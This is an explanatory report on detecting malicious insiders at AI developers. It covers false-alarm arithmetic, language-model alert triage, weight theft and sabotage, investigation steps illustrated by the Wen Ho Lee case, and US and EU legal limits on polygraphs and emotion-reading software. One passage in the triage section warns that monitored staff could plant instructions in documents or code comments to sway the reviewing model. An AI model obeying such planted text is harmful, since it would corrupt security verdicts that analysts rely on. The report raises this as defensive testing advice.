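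In 2020 Duc Le, Nur Zincir-Heywood and Malcolm Heywood reported detecting up to 85 percent of malicious insiders in CERT data with a false-positive rate of 0.78 percent. Anyone applying that rate needs to know whether it is a share of innocent people or of innocent person-days. At the example company, flagging 0.78 percent of innocent people over the whole period would produce about 39 false flags, while flagging 0.78 percent of innocent person-days would produce about 9,750 false alerts a year.

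*Confront Insider Threat* (2025) tuned a language model on descriptions of user behaviour and reported an F1 score of 0.89 on version 6.2 of the dataset. The score is strong for this dataset, but it is based on only five offenders.

The planted offenders are also far too easy to separate from everyone else. In one CERT scenario, an employee who has never used a removable drive or worked after hours starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the organisation. A security team could catch this with a rule that flags uploads to WikiLeaks. In another, an employee visits job websites, contacts a competitor and then copies far more data to a removable drive than before.

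The designers of a simulation decide what both normal work and an offence look like. A detector can score well by learning to tell these two scripted behaviours apart, even if real thieves behave differently. The simulated office also lacks researchers who move terabytes of data for legitimate reasons, so an AI developer would probably see a higher false-positive rate than the published ones.

The base rate can also be unrealistically high. Seven percent of the users in version 4.2 are malicious, 70 times the share assumed for the example company. The higher share inflates a detector's predictive value.

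### Alert arithmetic for the example company

If 5,000 staff each work 250 days a year, the company has 1.25 million person-days to monitor. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them produces 1,250 false alerts a year, or 5 per working day. The table assumes that an analyst needs half an hour to close a false alert.

| False-positive rate per person-day | False alerts a year | False alerts per working day | Analyst hours a year |
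|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,500 | 50 | 6,250 |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | 5 | 625 |
| 0.01% | 125 | 0.5 | 63 |

At a rate of 0.1 percent, one analyst could handle the false alerts in about a third of a working year. At 1 percent, the company would need three or four analysts. It could reach 1 percent without noticing if it ran ten independent detectors that each have a rate of 0.1 percent.

The number of true alerts depends on how many days an insider spends doing something detectable. If each of the 5 malicious insiders does so on 10 days a year, and the detector flags half of those days, it would produce 25 true alerts along with the 1,250 false ones. About 2 percent of alerts would then be true, which is four times the predictive value of the screening test assumed earlier for the same workforce.

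A detector has several chances to flag an insider who causes harm on more than one day. If it flags only 10 percent of harmful days, and the days are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of flagging the insider at least once over 10 such days. The days may well not be independent, because a detector that cannot recognise someone's method of copying files will miss it every time.

False alerts accumulate in the same way. If they fell at random, about 22 percent of honest staff, or 1,100 people, would trigger at least one in a year. In practice they would probably concentrate on people with unusual jobs, and a few researchers might trigger dozens. But closing an alert often requires only checking a project record, without an accusation or even a conversation. A false alert can therefore do much less harm than a failed polygraph test, as long as the company does not tally a person's alerts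 as evidence against them.

Monitoring only the 500 people who can reach model weights would reduce false alerts to 125 a year. If all 5 insiders were in that group, one alert in six would be true. If none of them were, the monitoring would miss all 5, although it would still save analysts' time.

### Language models as a first reader

Language models might take over some of the first review, because they can read an email, a server log and a code change together. *OrgForge-IT*, the benchmark built on synthetic company data, cites work in which several models compared email, server and network activity and raised substantially fewer false alarms than systems that used only one source.

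If a model reviewed the example company's 1,275 alerts, dismissing 90 percent of the false ones and keeping 90 percent of the true ones, analysts would receive about 125 false alerts and 22 or 23 true ones. The share of true alerts would rise from 2 to 15 percent. This calculation assumes that the model does equally well on the alerts that are hardest to judge. If it relies on the same clues as the detector, it will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes.

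Researchers are trying several designs. *DMFI* (2025) tunes language models to analyse two kinds of log information. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) applies models without training them on examples, using a structured set of warning signs. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) addresses a company's need to check afterwards why a model dismissed an alert.

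Much of the testing still uses simulated offenders. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models to write system log messages, 1 percent of which showed signs of an insider threat, and then used language models to look for that 1 percent. The models may do well on such a test because they represent suspicious activity in the same way as the models that wrote the messages.

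Real harm is also likely to be much rarer than 1 percent. If a detector caught 90 percent of harmful entries and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones, 48 percent of its flags would be correct in a log where 1 percent of entries were harmful. In the example company, where 50 of 1.25 million person-days are harmful, a detector with the same two rates would be correct in 0.4 percent of its flags.

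OrgForge-IT gives models a more realistic task, although the company and its offenders are synthetic. The models read 51 days of raw company records, seven days at a time, and have to find the scattered clues themselves. OrgForge-IT criticises other recent tests for reducing security work largely to multiple-choice questions.

A company that uses a language model this way takes on two further risks. Analysts may trust its verdicts too much. Baweja and colleagues say extensive research has documented this habit in people who use AI systems. The people being monitored also write much of the text the model reads, so an insider could put instructions to the model in a document or a code comment. The company should test whether such text can change the model's verdict.

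### Theft and sabotage

Model weights are large, and a thief has to get them out of the company. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 4.4 hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes more than 18 days, which gives analysts time to notice.

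The company can also monitor data leaving its network instead of each person's behavior. Researchers may move weights between internal servers every day, but few have a reason to send them to an outside address. An alert for any such transfer does not require a baseline for each researcher, so it avoids much of the difficulty described above. Smaller secrets are harder to protect this way, since Ding's 14,000 pages were tiny compared with a set of weights and an important research idea may fit in a paragraph.

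Insiders can commit sabotage without exceeding their authorised access. A researcher with permission to edit training code can submit a harmful change through the usual channel, and the change may be only one line long. Delaney and colleagues list other targets, including training data, safety evaluations and the automated graders that help train a model. They warn that such damage could build up over successive models and be hard to detect.

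A harmful change may also look exactly like a mistake. Suppose 1,000 of the example company's staff write research code and each makes one damaging error a month, for a total of 12,000 errors a year. If each of the 5 malicious insiders made one deliberate damaging change that year, a detector that found every damaging change would find 12,005, of which 0.04 percent would be sabotage.

The detector would still be worth having, because the company wants to fix its errors whoever made them. Code review, automated tests and repeated training runs can expose a bad result without anyone judging a colleague's motives. Investigators can look into intent later, for example if one person made several similar changes and tried to hide them, but they need a reliable record of who changed what.

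Timing matters more for theft than for sabotage. Once weights have left the company, it cannot get every copy back, so an alert reviewed 13 days later may be useless. A company that discovers sabotage after 13 days may be able to restore an earlier version of the code or data, though it loses the work done since. It is in a worse position if it has already used the corrupted results to train another model.

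### Authorised users and administrators

Insiders already have permission to open the files, so they don't have to break in and risk setting off an alarm as an outside attacker would. If a researcher reads a confidential design for work and remembers it, or photographs the screen with a phone, the log shows only routine access. Computer monitoring also misses what people do away from their computers; at OpenAI, for example, a physical sweep found the recording device in the conference room.

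Administrators are harder to monitor because they may be able to change permissions, create accounts or alter the logs. They may also know which activity triggers alerts. A company can copy its logs to a separate system that these administrators do not control, and have other staff review their activity. It should also treat a gap in the logs as an alert, although most gaps will come from ordinary faults.

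Even a well-run monitoring system may not stop an insider who has a foreign government's help. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the security standard the company was then using. They recommend that developers tell regulators confidentially whether they log all use of their internal models and whether they search those logs for anomalies.

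They also recommend security tests that simulate insiders, including ones working with a foreign intelligence service. The example company could ask trusted staff to try to move dummy files out of its systems, or to submit harmless changes that look like sabotage, without telling the analysts. If the analysts caught 14 of 20 attempts, their sensitivity would be roughly 70 percent for the methods the testers tried, though a real insider might use a different one.

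## What to do when someone is flagged

A flag can come from a failed test, a record check, a monitoring alert or a worried colleague. The developer then has to decide how to treat a person who is probably innocent but might already be copying model weights.

### Twelve people and one leaked file

Suppose a confidential research plan from the example company reaches a journalist. Only 12 people could open the file, and one of them leaked it. Before any testing, each has a one in 12 chance of being the leaker, or about 8 percent. The company gives them the test assumed earlier, with 80 percent sensitivity and a 16 percent false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a person who fails is the leaker:

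(0.80 × 1/12) / (0.80 × 1/12 + 0.16 × 11/12) = 31 percent

The leak has narrowed the search to 12 people. If one of them passes the test, the chance that they are a malicious insider falls to 2 percent. When the company screened all 5,000 staff with the same test, even a person who failed had only a 0.5 percent chance of being one. The test is no more accurate now, but each person tested is more likely to be a malicious insider to begin with.

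A person who fails the test is about 15 times as likely to be the leaker as one who passes, so it makes sense to investigate that person first. But there is still a 69 percent chance that the person is innocent. Most of the people a company dismissed on this evidence would be innocent, and the real leaker would keep their job if the company then stopped investigating.

If all 12 take the test, there is an 85 percent chance that at least one innocent person fails. The company should wait for all the results, because the chance that someone who failed is the leaker depends on how many others failed. If only one person fails, that chance is 66 percent. If three fail, it is 29 percent for each of them.

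These figures also hold only if the list of suspects is complete. If there is a one-in-five chance that the file got out some other way, for example through a hacked account, the 31 percent falls to 26 percent.

### One polygraph record, opposite readings

The case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, led Congress to order polygraph screening at the nuclear laboratories. In late 1998 he was the FBI's main suspect in the loss of design secrets for the W88 warhead. On 23 December an examiner from Wackenhut, a security contractor, gave him a polygraph test for the Department of Energy. Lee answered no to four questions, including whether he had ever committed espionage against the United States.

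The examiner concluded that Lee was not being deceptive and told FBI agents that he "blew it away", according to *The FBI's Investigation of Wen Ho Lee and Sylvia Lee*, a chapter of the Justice Department's review of the case. Attkisson reported for CBS News, in *Wen Ho Lee's Problematic Polygraph*, that two other polygraph examiners at the Energy Department's Albuquerque test centre agreed. But when Energy Department supervisors reviewed the charts in January, they could not reproduce the result and gave no opinion on whether Lee had been truthful. On 2 February the FBI's polygraph unit decided from the same charts that he had not passed.

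Richard Keifer, then chairman of the American Polygraph Association and a former head of the FBI's polygraph programme, reviewed the scores for CBS. He called them "crystal clear" and said he had never scored anyone so high on the truthful side. But the National Research Council wrote that nobody could interpret the conflicting accounts without the charts, which it did not have.

Officials acted on each reading in turn. On 22 January the FBI's Albuquerque office, believing Lee had passed, sent headquarters a memo that essentially cleared him, though nobody had yet searched his computer files or interviewed many of his former colleagues. The Department of Energy was about to restore his access to secrets when the FBI telephoned with its new reading. The FBI tested him again on 10 February and judged two of his answers deceptive and two inconclusive. He lost his job on 8 March.

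By then Lee had agreed to a search of his office, which led investigators to evidence that he had mishandled some of the laboratory's most sensitive computer files. In December 1999 prosecutors indicted him on 59 counts, none of them for espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. He spent 278 days in custody, at first in solitary confinement for all but one hour a week. He then pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 58.

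Judge James Parker told Lee that he had committed a serious crime, but apologised for the unfair way the government had held him (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2000). In the plea agreement, both sides accepted that the reliability of any future polygraph test of Lee might be open to conflicting interpretations.

The list of suspects may also have been too short. The Albuquerque memo raised that possibility, and in September 1999 the FBI's director told Congress the bureau was widening its inquiry to people at other weapons sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hearings Reveal FBI Had Doubts Lee Was China Spy*.

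### The steps and who decides

An AI developer can avoid some of these mistakes by fixing the order of steps in advance and giving the decisions to different people.

| Step | Who decides | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Security analyst, under a standing rule | Logs expire or the person deletes files |
| Check for innocent explanations | Analyst, with a technical expert from another team | The questions start a rumour |
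| Reduce access if necessary | Executive responsible for the model weights | A precaution becomes a punishment |
| Seek independent evidence | Lead investigator | Investigators look only for signs of guilt |
| Interview | Trained interviewer | Threats replace questions |
| Decide | Panel that took no part in the investigation | The panel counts the same evidence twice |
| Hear an appeal | Senior manager with no earlier role | The person cannot see the evidence |
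| Record the outcome | Manager of the screening programme | A cleared person remains under suspicion |

An analyst can copy the logs of all 12 suspects immediately, because this doesn't require accusing anyone. Wen Ho Lee began deleting files in mid-January 1999 and continued after the February test. The FBI did not ask to search his computer until three weeks after that test. Specter (2000) called this delay inexplicable in *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee*.

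Checking for innocent explanations takes several kinds of knowledge. In January 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on forming an insider-threat team from several disciplines. According to Covington's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026), the guidance is also relevant to organisations outside critical infrastructure. An AI developer's team would need someone who can recognise an ordinary training run and check whether an AI agent was using the flagged person's account.

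### Reducing access during an inquiry

A company can justify suspending someone's access on much weaker evidence than dismissing them, because a suspension can be reversed. If one of the 12 suspects has access to model weights, suspending that access for two weeks does little harm compared with a theft that might take a few hours. The same rule would be far too disruptive in general screening. If all 803 people flagged at the example company were unable to work for two weeks, the company would lose more than 30 years of working time.

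The company could instead require two-person approval for all 12 suspects, meaning that a second authorised person must agree to each sensitive action. This would protect the weights without singling any of them out.

Investigators sometimes want to leave a suspect's access unchanged so they can watch what the person does. The Department of Energy let Lee keep his access to secrets for 16 months while the FBI's inquiry languished. Specter, a US senator, proposed requiring the FBI in such cases to tell the head of the agency in writing and include a plan to limit the harm. A company could adopt the same rule, so that the executive responsible for the weights knowingly accepts the risk.

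An access restriction needs a review date, but that date should not be a deadline for deciding whether someone is guilty. The Energy Department suspended Wen Ho Lee's access the day after he was said to have passed a polygraph, and gave the FBI 30 days to resolve the case. The Justice Department's reviewers thought the Energy Department was entitled to set itself a deadline, but that the FBI should not have accepted it for its own investigation. They described the memo clearing Lee as a rush job whose only virtue was meeting the deadline.

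### Evidence independent of the flag

The best evidence in Lee's case was in the laboratory's logs. In 1993 a system for detecting unusual computer use flagged his large downloads, but the official who knew about them neither acted nor told the department's counterintelligence staff. When the FBI later asked for access to Lee's computer, the head of the counterintelligence team did not know that Lee had consented in writing to monitoring.

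In the 12-suspect example, suppose investigators find in the logs that the person who failed the test copied the plan to a private device the night before the leak. If the leaker would certainly have made such a copy and one innocent person in ten would have made one too, the chance of guilt rises from 31 to 82 percent. This holds only if the copying is independent of the test result. If investigators searched only that person's logs, they would not know how many of the other 11 had done the same.

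People who know about an earlier flag may also read unclear evidence as a sign of guilt, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *The effects of prior expectations and outcome knowledge on polygraph examiners' decisions* (Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar, 1994) reports two experiments in which expectations swayed examiners when the charts gave no clear indication of guilt or innocence. *The role of prior expectations in polygraph examiners decisions* reports a later experiment by the same researchers that found no such effect. Seven police examiners each tested four innocent people suspected of cheating on an aptitude test, after hearing that two of the four were probably guilty. With only 28 tests, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

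Formal scoring rules may not make polygraph examiners resistant to bias. *Believing Is Seeing* (2018), a paper in the American Polygraph Association's journal, concluded that the evidence does not support the idea that manual scoring systems do so. Expectations might explain why examiners read Lee's charts differently, but nobody has shown this.

A second reviewer can repeat the first one's mistake. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) describe how the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an American, Brandon Mayfield. After his arrest, a fingerprint examiner working for his defence agreed with the match. Spanish authorities then matched the print to someone else, and the US government apologised and paid two million dollars.

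If a second polygraph examiner just repeats the first one's conclusion, the chance of guilt stays at 31 percent, but a panel that treated the second reading as an independent failed test would put it at 69 percent. To prevent this mistake, the company could give an analyst the logs of all 12 suspects with their names removed, without saying who failed the polygraph. In its guidance, NHS Scotland tells workplace investigators to look for evidence against the allegation as well as for it.

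### Interview, decision and appeal

The interview should come after the record search, so that the interviewer has evidence to use strategically. The FBI questioned Lee twice in the same week in March 1999. On 5 March agents held a long, well-planned interview, and he consented to the search at the start of it. On 7 March they told him about 30 times that he had failed his polygraphs. They also reminded him that the government had executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had also professed their innocence of espionage, but he confessed to nothing.

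The *Security Investigations Quick Guide* (2023), written for employers by Britain's National Protective Security Authority, recommends that an experienced, trained investigator gather evidence lawfully, record all enquiries and report to the person who will consider the findings. A disciplinary hearing then decides whether misconduct is more likely than not. If the hearing finds the case unproven, the employer should take no further action against the individual.

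A 31 percent chance of guilt does not meet even that standard. The 66 percent chance for a lone failure would meet it, but that figure depends on error rates that nobody has measured reliably. The Department of Energy's screening programme worked under a similar restriction. The Congressional Research Service reports that a statute barred the department from punishing anyone solely for failing a polygraph, unless it had made reasonable efforts to verify the person's answers by other means.

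NPSA's *Investigation & Disciplinary* warns that overreacting can lead to employment tribunals and an unhappy workforce, while failing to act can teach staff to disregard security rules. In one example of inaction, Google closed its December 2023 inquiry into Linwei Ding after he signed a false statement.

If the panel decides to dismiss someone, the company has to manage the departure. CISA revised its main insider-threat guide on 9 September 2026, partly to cover hostile departures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The recommended steps include removing physical and remote access based on risk, recovering equipment and preventing unescorted visits afterwards (Arries, 2026, *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance*).

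An appeal is useful only if the flagged person can see enough of the evidence to respond to it, and the manager hearing the appeal can restore both the person's job and their access. If some of the evidence might reveal how the company detects theft, the company could give the person a summary and the manager the full record.

### Measuring the programme's own errors

A company can learn from its flags only if it records how each case ended. The record should include the original score, the threshold, the evidence that settled the case, the hours spent and the result of any appeal. Unresolved cases should have their own category. If the example company confirmed 3 of its 803 flags, cleared 760 and left 40 unresolved, the true predictive value could be from 0.4 to 5.4 percent. The company should correct old entries when new evidence emerges, and keep cleared flags out of the files that analysts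 see in later cases.

Reviewers cannot tell whether the test works if they follow up only the people it flagged. They also need to give the same review to a random sample of people who were not flagged. Suppose they find undeclared outside work among 40 of the 803 people flagged and 10 of 200 people who were not. Both rates are about 5 percent, so the test has not helped to find undeclared work.

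The comparison is fair only if reviewers spend the same effort on each person and do not know who was flagged. A computer should pick the sample, and staff should know that some reviews are random, so that a review does not imply suspicion. The Department of Energy's random counterintelligence evaluations are a precedent for reviewing people without a specific concern, though they include a polygraph, which these reviews would not need.

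Random reviews are much less informative about rare, serious offences. The example company's test misses one of the 5 malicious insiders on average, leaving that person among about 4,200 people who were not flagged. A random sample of 200 of them would have only about a 5 percent chance of including the missed insider, and the reviewers might still not recognise the offence. Even if reviewers could recognise every offence and found none in the sample, as many as 60 malicious insiders could plausibly remain in the unflagged group. The simulated thefts described in the previous section would give a better estimate of how many real thefts the monitoring misses.

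## Legal limits and the costs to staff and research

A private AI developer in the United States could not lawfully use several of the methods described so far, even if they were far more accurate. The table lists the main limits as of December 2026.

| Practice | Position of a private developer |
|---|---|
| Polygraph screening of applicants or staff | Illegal throughout the US |
| Polygraph test after a known theft | Lawful under strict federal conditions, but a California employer cannot make anyone take it |
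| Written integrity test | Outside the federal ban on lie detectors |
| AI that infers emotions from faces or voices | Illegal at work in the EU, and in California from January 2027 |
| AI that infers emotions from written messages | Outside the EU ban, but illegal in California from January 2027 |
| Logging activity on company systems | Generally lawful, subject to privacy law |
| Dismissal on a software score alone | Illegal in California from July 2027, and restricted in the EU |
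| Screening by national origin | Illegal in the US, with a narrow national security exception |

### The US ban on lie detectors

Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act in 1988. The federal rules in eCFR's *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), as they stood in August 2026, bar most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an applicant or employee take a lie-detector test. These employers also may not ask about the results of a test that someone else gave, or punish anyone for refusing a test. The ban protects staff of any nationality, and it still applies when a company tests people abroad but prepares the paperwork in an American office.

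The term "lie detector" covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion on a person's honesty, but not written honesty tests. Software that claims to spot lies from faces or eye movements probably counts, although the rules don't mention it.

Employers may not pretend to use a polygraph either. It is illegal to attach someone to a machine without intending to read the results, to leave one in the interview room, or to hint that one might be used later. A private developer therefore could not run the sham-polygraph experiments described earlier, though government agencies could, because the Act exempts them as employers.

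The maximum penalty is $26,262 per violation. If the example company tested all 5,000 staff and the Labor Department counted each test as one violation, the penalties could reach $131 million. Staff can also sue for reinstatement and lost pay. They cannot waive these rights in an employment contract.

### Testing after a known loss

The Act has a narrow exception for an employer investigating a specific incident that has harmed its business. Theft of trade secrets and sabotage qualify, but a threatened loss does not. The employer may then ask an employee to take a polygraph test, but no other lie-detector test, if the employee had access to the property and the employer has a reasonable suspicion that this particular employee was involved.

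Access alone does not justify suspicion unless only one person had it and the employer has ruled out other explanations. The company in the previous section's example therefore could not test all 12 people who had access to the leaked research plan. It would need a further fact about each person it tested, such as an unexplained copy of the file. In effect, this requirement raises the base rate of guilt among the people tested.

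At least 48 hours before the polygraph test, not counting weekends and holidays, the employer must give the employee a signed statement describing the loss, the employee's access and the grounds for suspicion. This would give a thief two days' warning, so the company should copy its logs before giving the statement. The rule also makes the concealed information test harder to use, because the employer must describe the incident without revealing the details the test relies on.

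The employee can read every question beforehand, consult a lawyer and stop the test at any time. The examiner may not ask about religion, politics, views on race, sexual behaviour or union activity. A test must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner may give no more than five in a day.

Federal law bars an employer from dismissing someone on the test result alone, but the standard for additional evidence is low, because the same access and suspicion that justified the test can meet it. If a suspected employee has a 20 percent chance of being guilty, failing the test assumed for the example company would raise that to 56 percent. The company could then meet the federal requirement and still have a 44 percent chance of dismissing an innocent person. Before acting, the employer must interview the employee again and give them the charts, the questions and the examiner's conclusions.

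The company can also report a theft to the police and let them test suspects, but it is not allowed to pay for the tests or receive the results.

### Government tests of contractors' staff

The federal government may give lie-detector tests to some employees of private companies for intelligence or counterintelligence purposes. These employees include staff of contractors to the Defense Department, the main intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's nuclear defence programmes, as well as contractors' staff whose duties involve top secret information. The exemption covers FBI contractors' employees only if they work on the FBI contract, a limit that is absent from the wording for Defense Department contractors.

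The exemptions in the eCFR do not let contractors give lie-detector tests. The government may therefore be able to test some engineers at an AI developer with a defence contract, while the company cannot.

Another exemption lets security firms test people they are hiring to protect certain assets, including "proprietary information". The exemption does not cover AI developers, because security must be the employer's main business. A guard company could use it when hiring someone to protect a room that holds only research data, unless state law forbids the test.

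### California's stricter rules

Federal law does not override stricter state laws. California, where many AI developers are based, forbids private employers to demand a polygraph or similar test as a condition of employment. An employer that requests one must tell the person in writing, at the time of the test, that it cannot be required, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 432.2*. The section was still in force in January 2026, according to FindLaw.

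A recent case began with the theft of about $70,000 in cash and marijuana from a licensed growing facility. The owner found a polygraph examiner online and had staff tested. One employee testified that the choice was to "take the test or basically get fired". Steven McDoniel, an assistant grower whom nobody had interviewed about the theft, was told after about 20 minutes of questioning that he had failed. He failed a second test and lost his job.

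In September 2025, a California appeal court upheld a jury's $100,000 award to McDoniel but reversed an award of about $212,000 for his lawyers' fees (California Court of Appeal's *McDoniel v. Kavry Management* (2025)). The ruling was the first to hold that breaking the state's polygraph law can support a claim for wrongful dismissal. The court noted that California's Supreme Court regards polygraph tests as an intrusion on constitutionally protected privacy, according to Seyfarth's *Prohibited Polygraph Provides Pecuniary Possibility for Plaintiff-Employee* (2025).

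### Software that reads emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The ban also covers recruitment and probation (HRD, *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*). A developer could not use the safety exception to justify monitoring employees' faces to protect its models, because the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the exception to protecting life and health, and exclude protecting property from theft.

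The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes that the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, so it may also cover a tool that claims to detect from someone's face that they plan to steal. The ban does not cover a tool that infers emotions from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

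According to Freshfields, a separate part of the Act forbids using AI to predict crime solely from profiling or personality traits. That rule is aimed mainly at policing, and it is less clear whether it applies to an employer protecting its own property.

California's version is broader in one respect. From 1 January 2027, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict an employee's emotional state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) defines these tools to include systems that collect employees' communications, so software that scans work messages for anger or stress would be illegal. The law also bans AI tools that measure activity in the brain or nerves. Lawyers could argue over whether that includes software that records sweating, which nerves control.

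The penalty is only $500 per violation, though Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* (2026) notes that the total could grow quickly if each employee or each use counts as a separate violation. Employers may still use such tools where a federal law or contract for national security work reasonably requires them.

### Monitoring and automated decisions

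US law generally lets employers log what staff do on company systems, particularly if staff know about it. California's consumer privacy law has covered employees since 2023. It requires many larger businesses to tell staff what data they collect and why, and lets staff ask to see it.

Employers face stricter rules under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They need a legal ground for monitoring, and consent seldom qualifies because staff can rarely refuse freely. An employer usually has to show that its interest in security outweighs the intrusion. It must collect no more data than it needs, delete the data once they have served their purpose, and assess high-risk monitoring before it begins. Criminal records have extra protection, so a company could not adopt the US government's continuous vetting unchanged in its European offices.

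Under rulings by the European Court of Human Rights, a specific loss can justify secret monitoring of staff that would be unlawful as a routine. In 2017 the court sided with Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him, finding that the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him how far its monitoring went. In 2019 the court accepted hidden cameras over the tills of a Spanish supermarket because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft and used them for only ten days.

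From 1 July 2027, California will also bar employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on an automated system's output. If an employer relies mainly on software for such a decision, a person must corroborate it, and the employee can ask for a description of the data used, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Unions sponsored the law and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of the cost, Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill a year earlier because he considered it too broad.

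The requirement for human review is weaker than it sounds, because the law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the score, without the independent evidence described in the previous section. An analyst who rereads the log behind an alert could confirm that a large download took place without learning whether it was theft.

### National origin and export controls

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to treat people worse because of their national origin. It has an exception for jobs subject to national security requirements imposed by a statute or presidential order, but a company's own worries about espionage do not qualify a job for that exception. A separate immigration law forbids most discrimination by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it.

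A developer can ask every employee about undeclared outside work, including work for a foreign government. Asking only staff born in China, or giving them stricter interviews, would be a serious legal risk. A rule that applies to everyone can also be unlawful if it mainly burdens one group and the employer cannot justify it. A rule that treats study or family abroad as a warning sign could be challenged on those grounds. California's law on automated decisions will forbid using software to infer an employee's protected characteristics, including national origin.

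Export-control law requires companies to consider nationality in some cases. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, US rules may treat this as an export to the colleague's country, and the company may need a licence. The requirement depends on the technology and the colleague's legal status, not on trustworthiness, so the company would need no licence to show the same technology to a disloyal US citizen. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum are generally exempt.

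An employer should keep export checks separate from checks on the right to work, and export staff should check legal status only for jobs that involve controlled technology. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Justice Department found that the company had combined the two and had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

### Staff who report safety concerns

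An employee who sends confidential documents outside the company may be stealing them or reporting a danger. California's SB 53, which Fisher Phillips' *Employer guide to California's new workplace laws coming in 2026* lists among the laws taking effect that year, protects some employees who report dangers. It covers employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate that they reasonably believe the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law's safety provisions.

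SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, and it does not cover many engineers' jobs. Other laws provide some of the missing protection. A general California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, and federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

Monitoring software cannot distinguish whistleblowing from theft. Suppose a researcher copies a safety evaluation to a private device and sends it to the attorney general. The logs would show an unusual download followed by a transfer to an outside address, just as they would for a theft. If the report then contributed to the researcher's dismissal, SB 53 would require the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway.

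OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a document on safety planning with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing sensitive material. He also said he had earlier sent board members a memo warning that the company was not protecting its model weights well enough from foreign spies, and that OpenAI gave the memo as a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but dismissing the author of a security warning after a leak inquiry may discourage others from giving such warnings.

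A developer can reduce the conflict by having a lawyer outside the security team review any case that might involve a protected report before investigators learn the person's name. It can also forbid investigators to search for staff contact with regulators. In 2024 OpenAI faced criticism for making departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their shares, a requirement it later dropped. It has since updated its policy on whistleblower complaints, following similar steps by Anthropic, according to The Information.

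### How monitoring affects stress, performance and rule-breaking

In a 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar found that electronic monitoring correlated slightly with higher stress (0.11) and lower job satisfaction (−0.10), and had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01). If half of all staff had above-average stress, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that roughly 55 percent of monitored staff had it, compared with 45 percent of the rest.

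Monitored staff also broke slightly more rules (the correlation between monitoring and misconduct at work was 0.09). This could be because employers monitor people who already cause trouble. But in an experiment with about 200 US employees, Chase Thiel and colleagues found that those who were told they were under surveillance were more likely to cheat on a task, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt they were treated fairly.

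Monitoring aimed at theft can work better. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour. The software looked for particular suspicious transactions, so it was more like an alert on outgoing model weights than a program that scores an engineer's whole working day. But the thefts were small and common, so the result may not apply to spies.

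Much of the other research concerns performance monitoring, such as counting keystrokes or timing calls. Security logs that nobody reads unless there is an alert may cause less stress, or more if staff fear being accused of espionage.

The National Research Council expected polygraph screening to lower morale and productivity and to discourage people from applying, but it gave no measurements of these effects. It also argued that false accusations do more harm when the people accused are vital to security. That was a concern at the nuclear laboratories, where some scientists opposed the tests. It also applies to the few people who know how to secure or evaluate an advanced AI model.

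### Scientists of Chinese descent and the China Initiative

The best evidence of wider harm to research comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The department ended it in February 2022, after several cases against academics collapsed. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 known cases in 2021 and found that only about a quarter included a charge of economic espionage and that nearly 90 percent of defendants were of Chinese heritage. Many of the cases against academics concerned undeclared ties to Chinese institutions.

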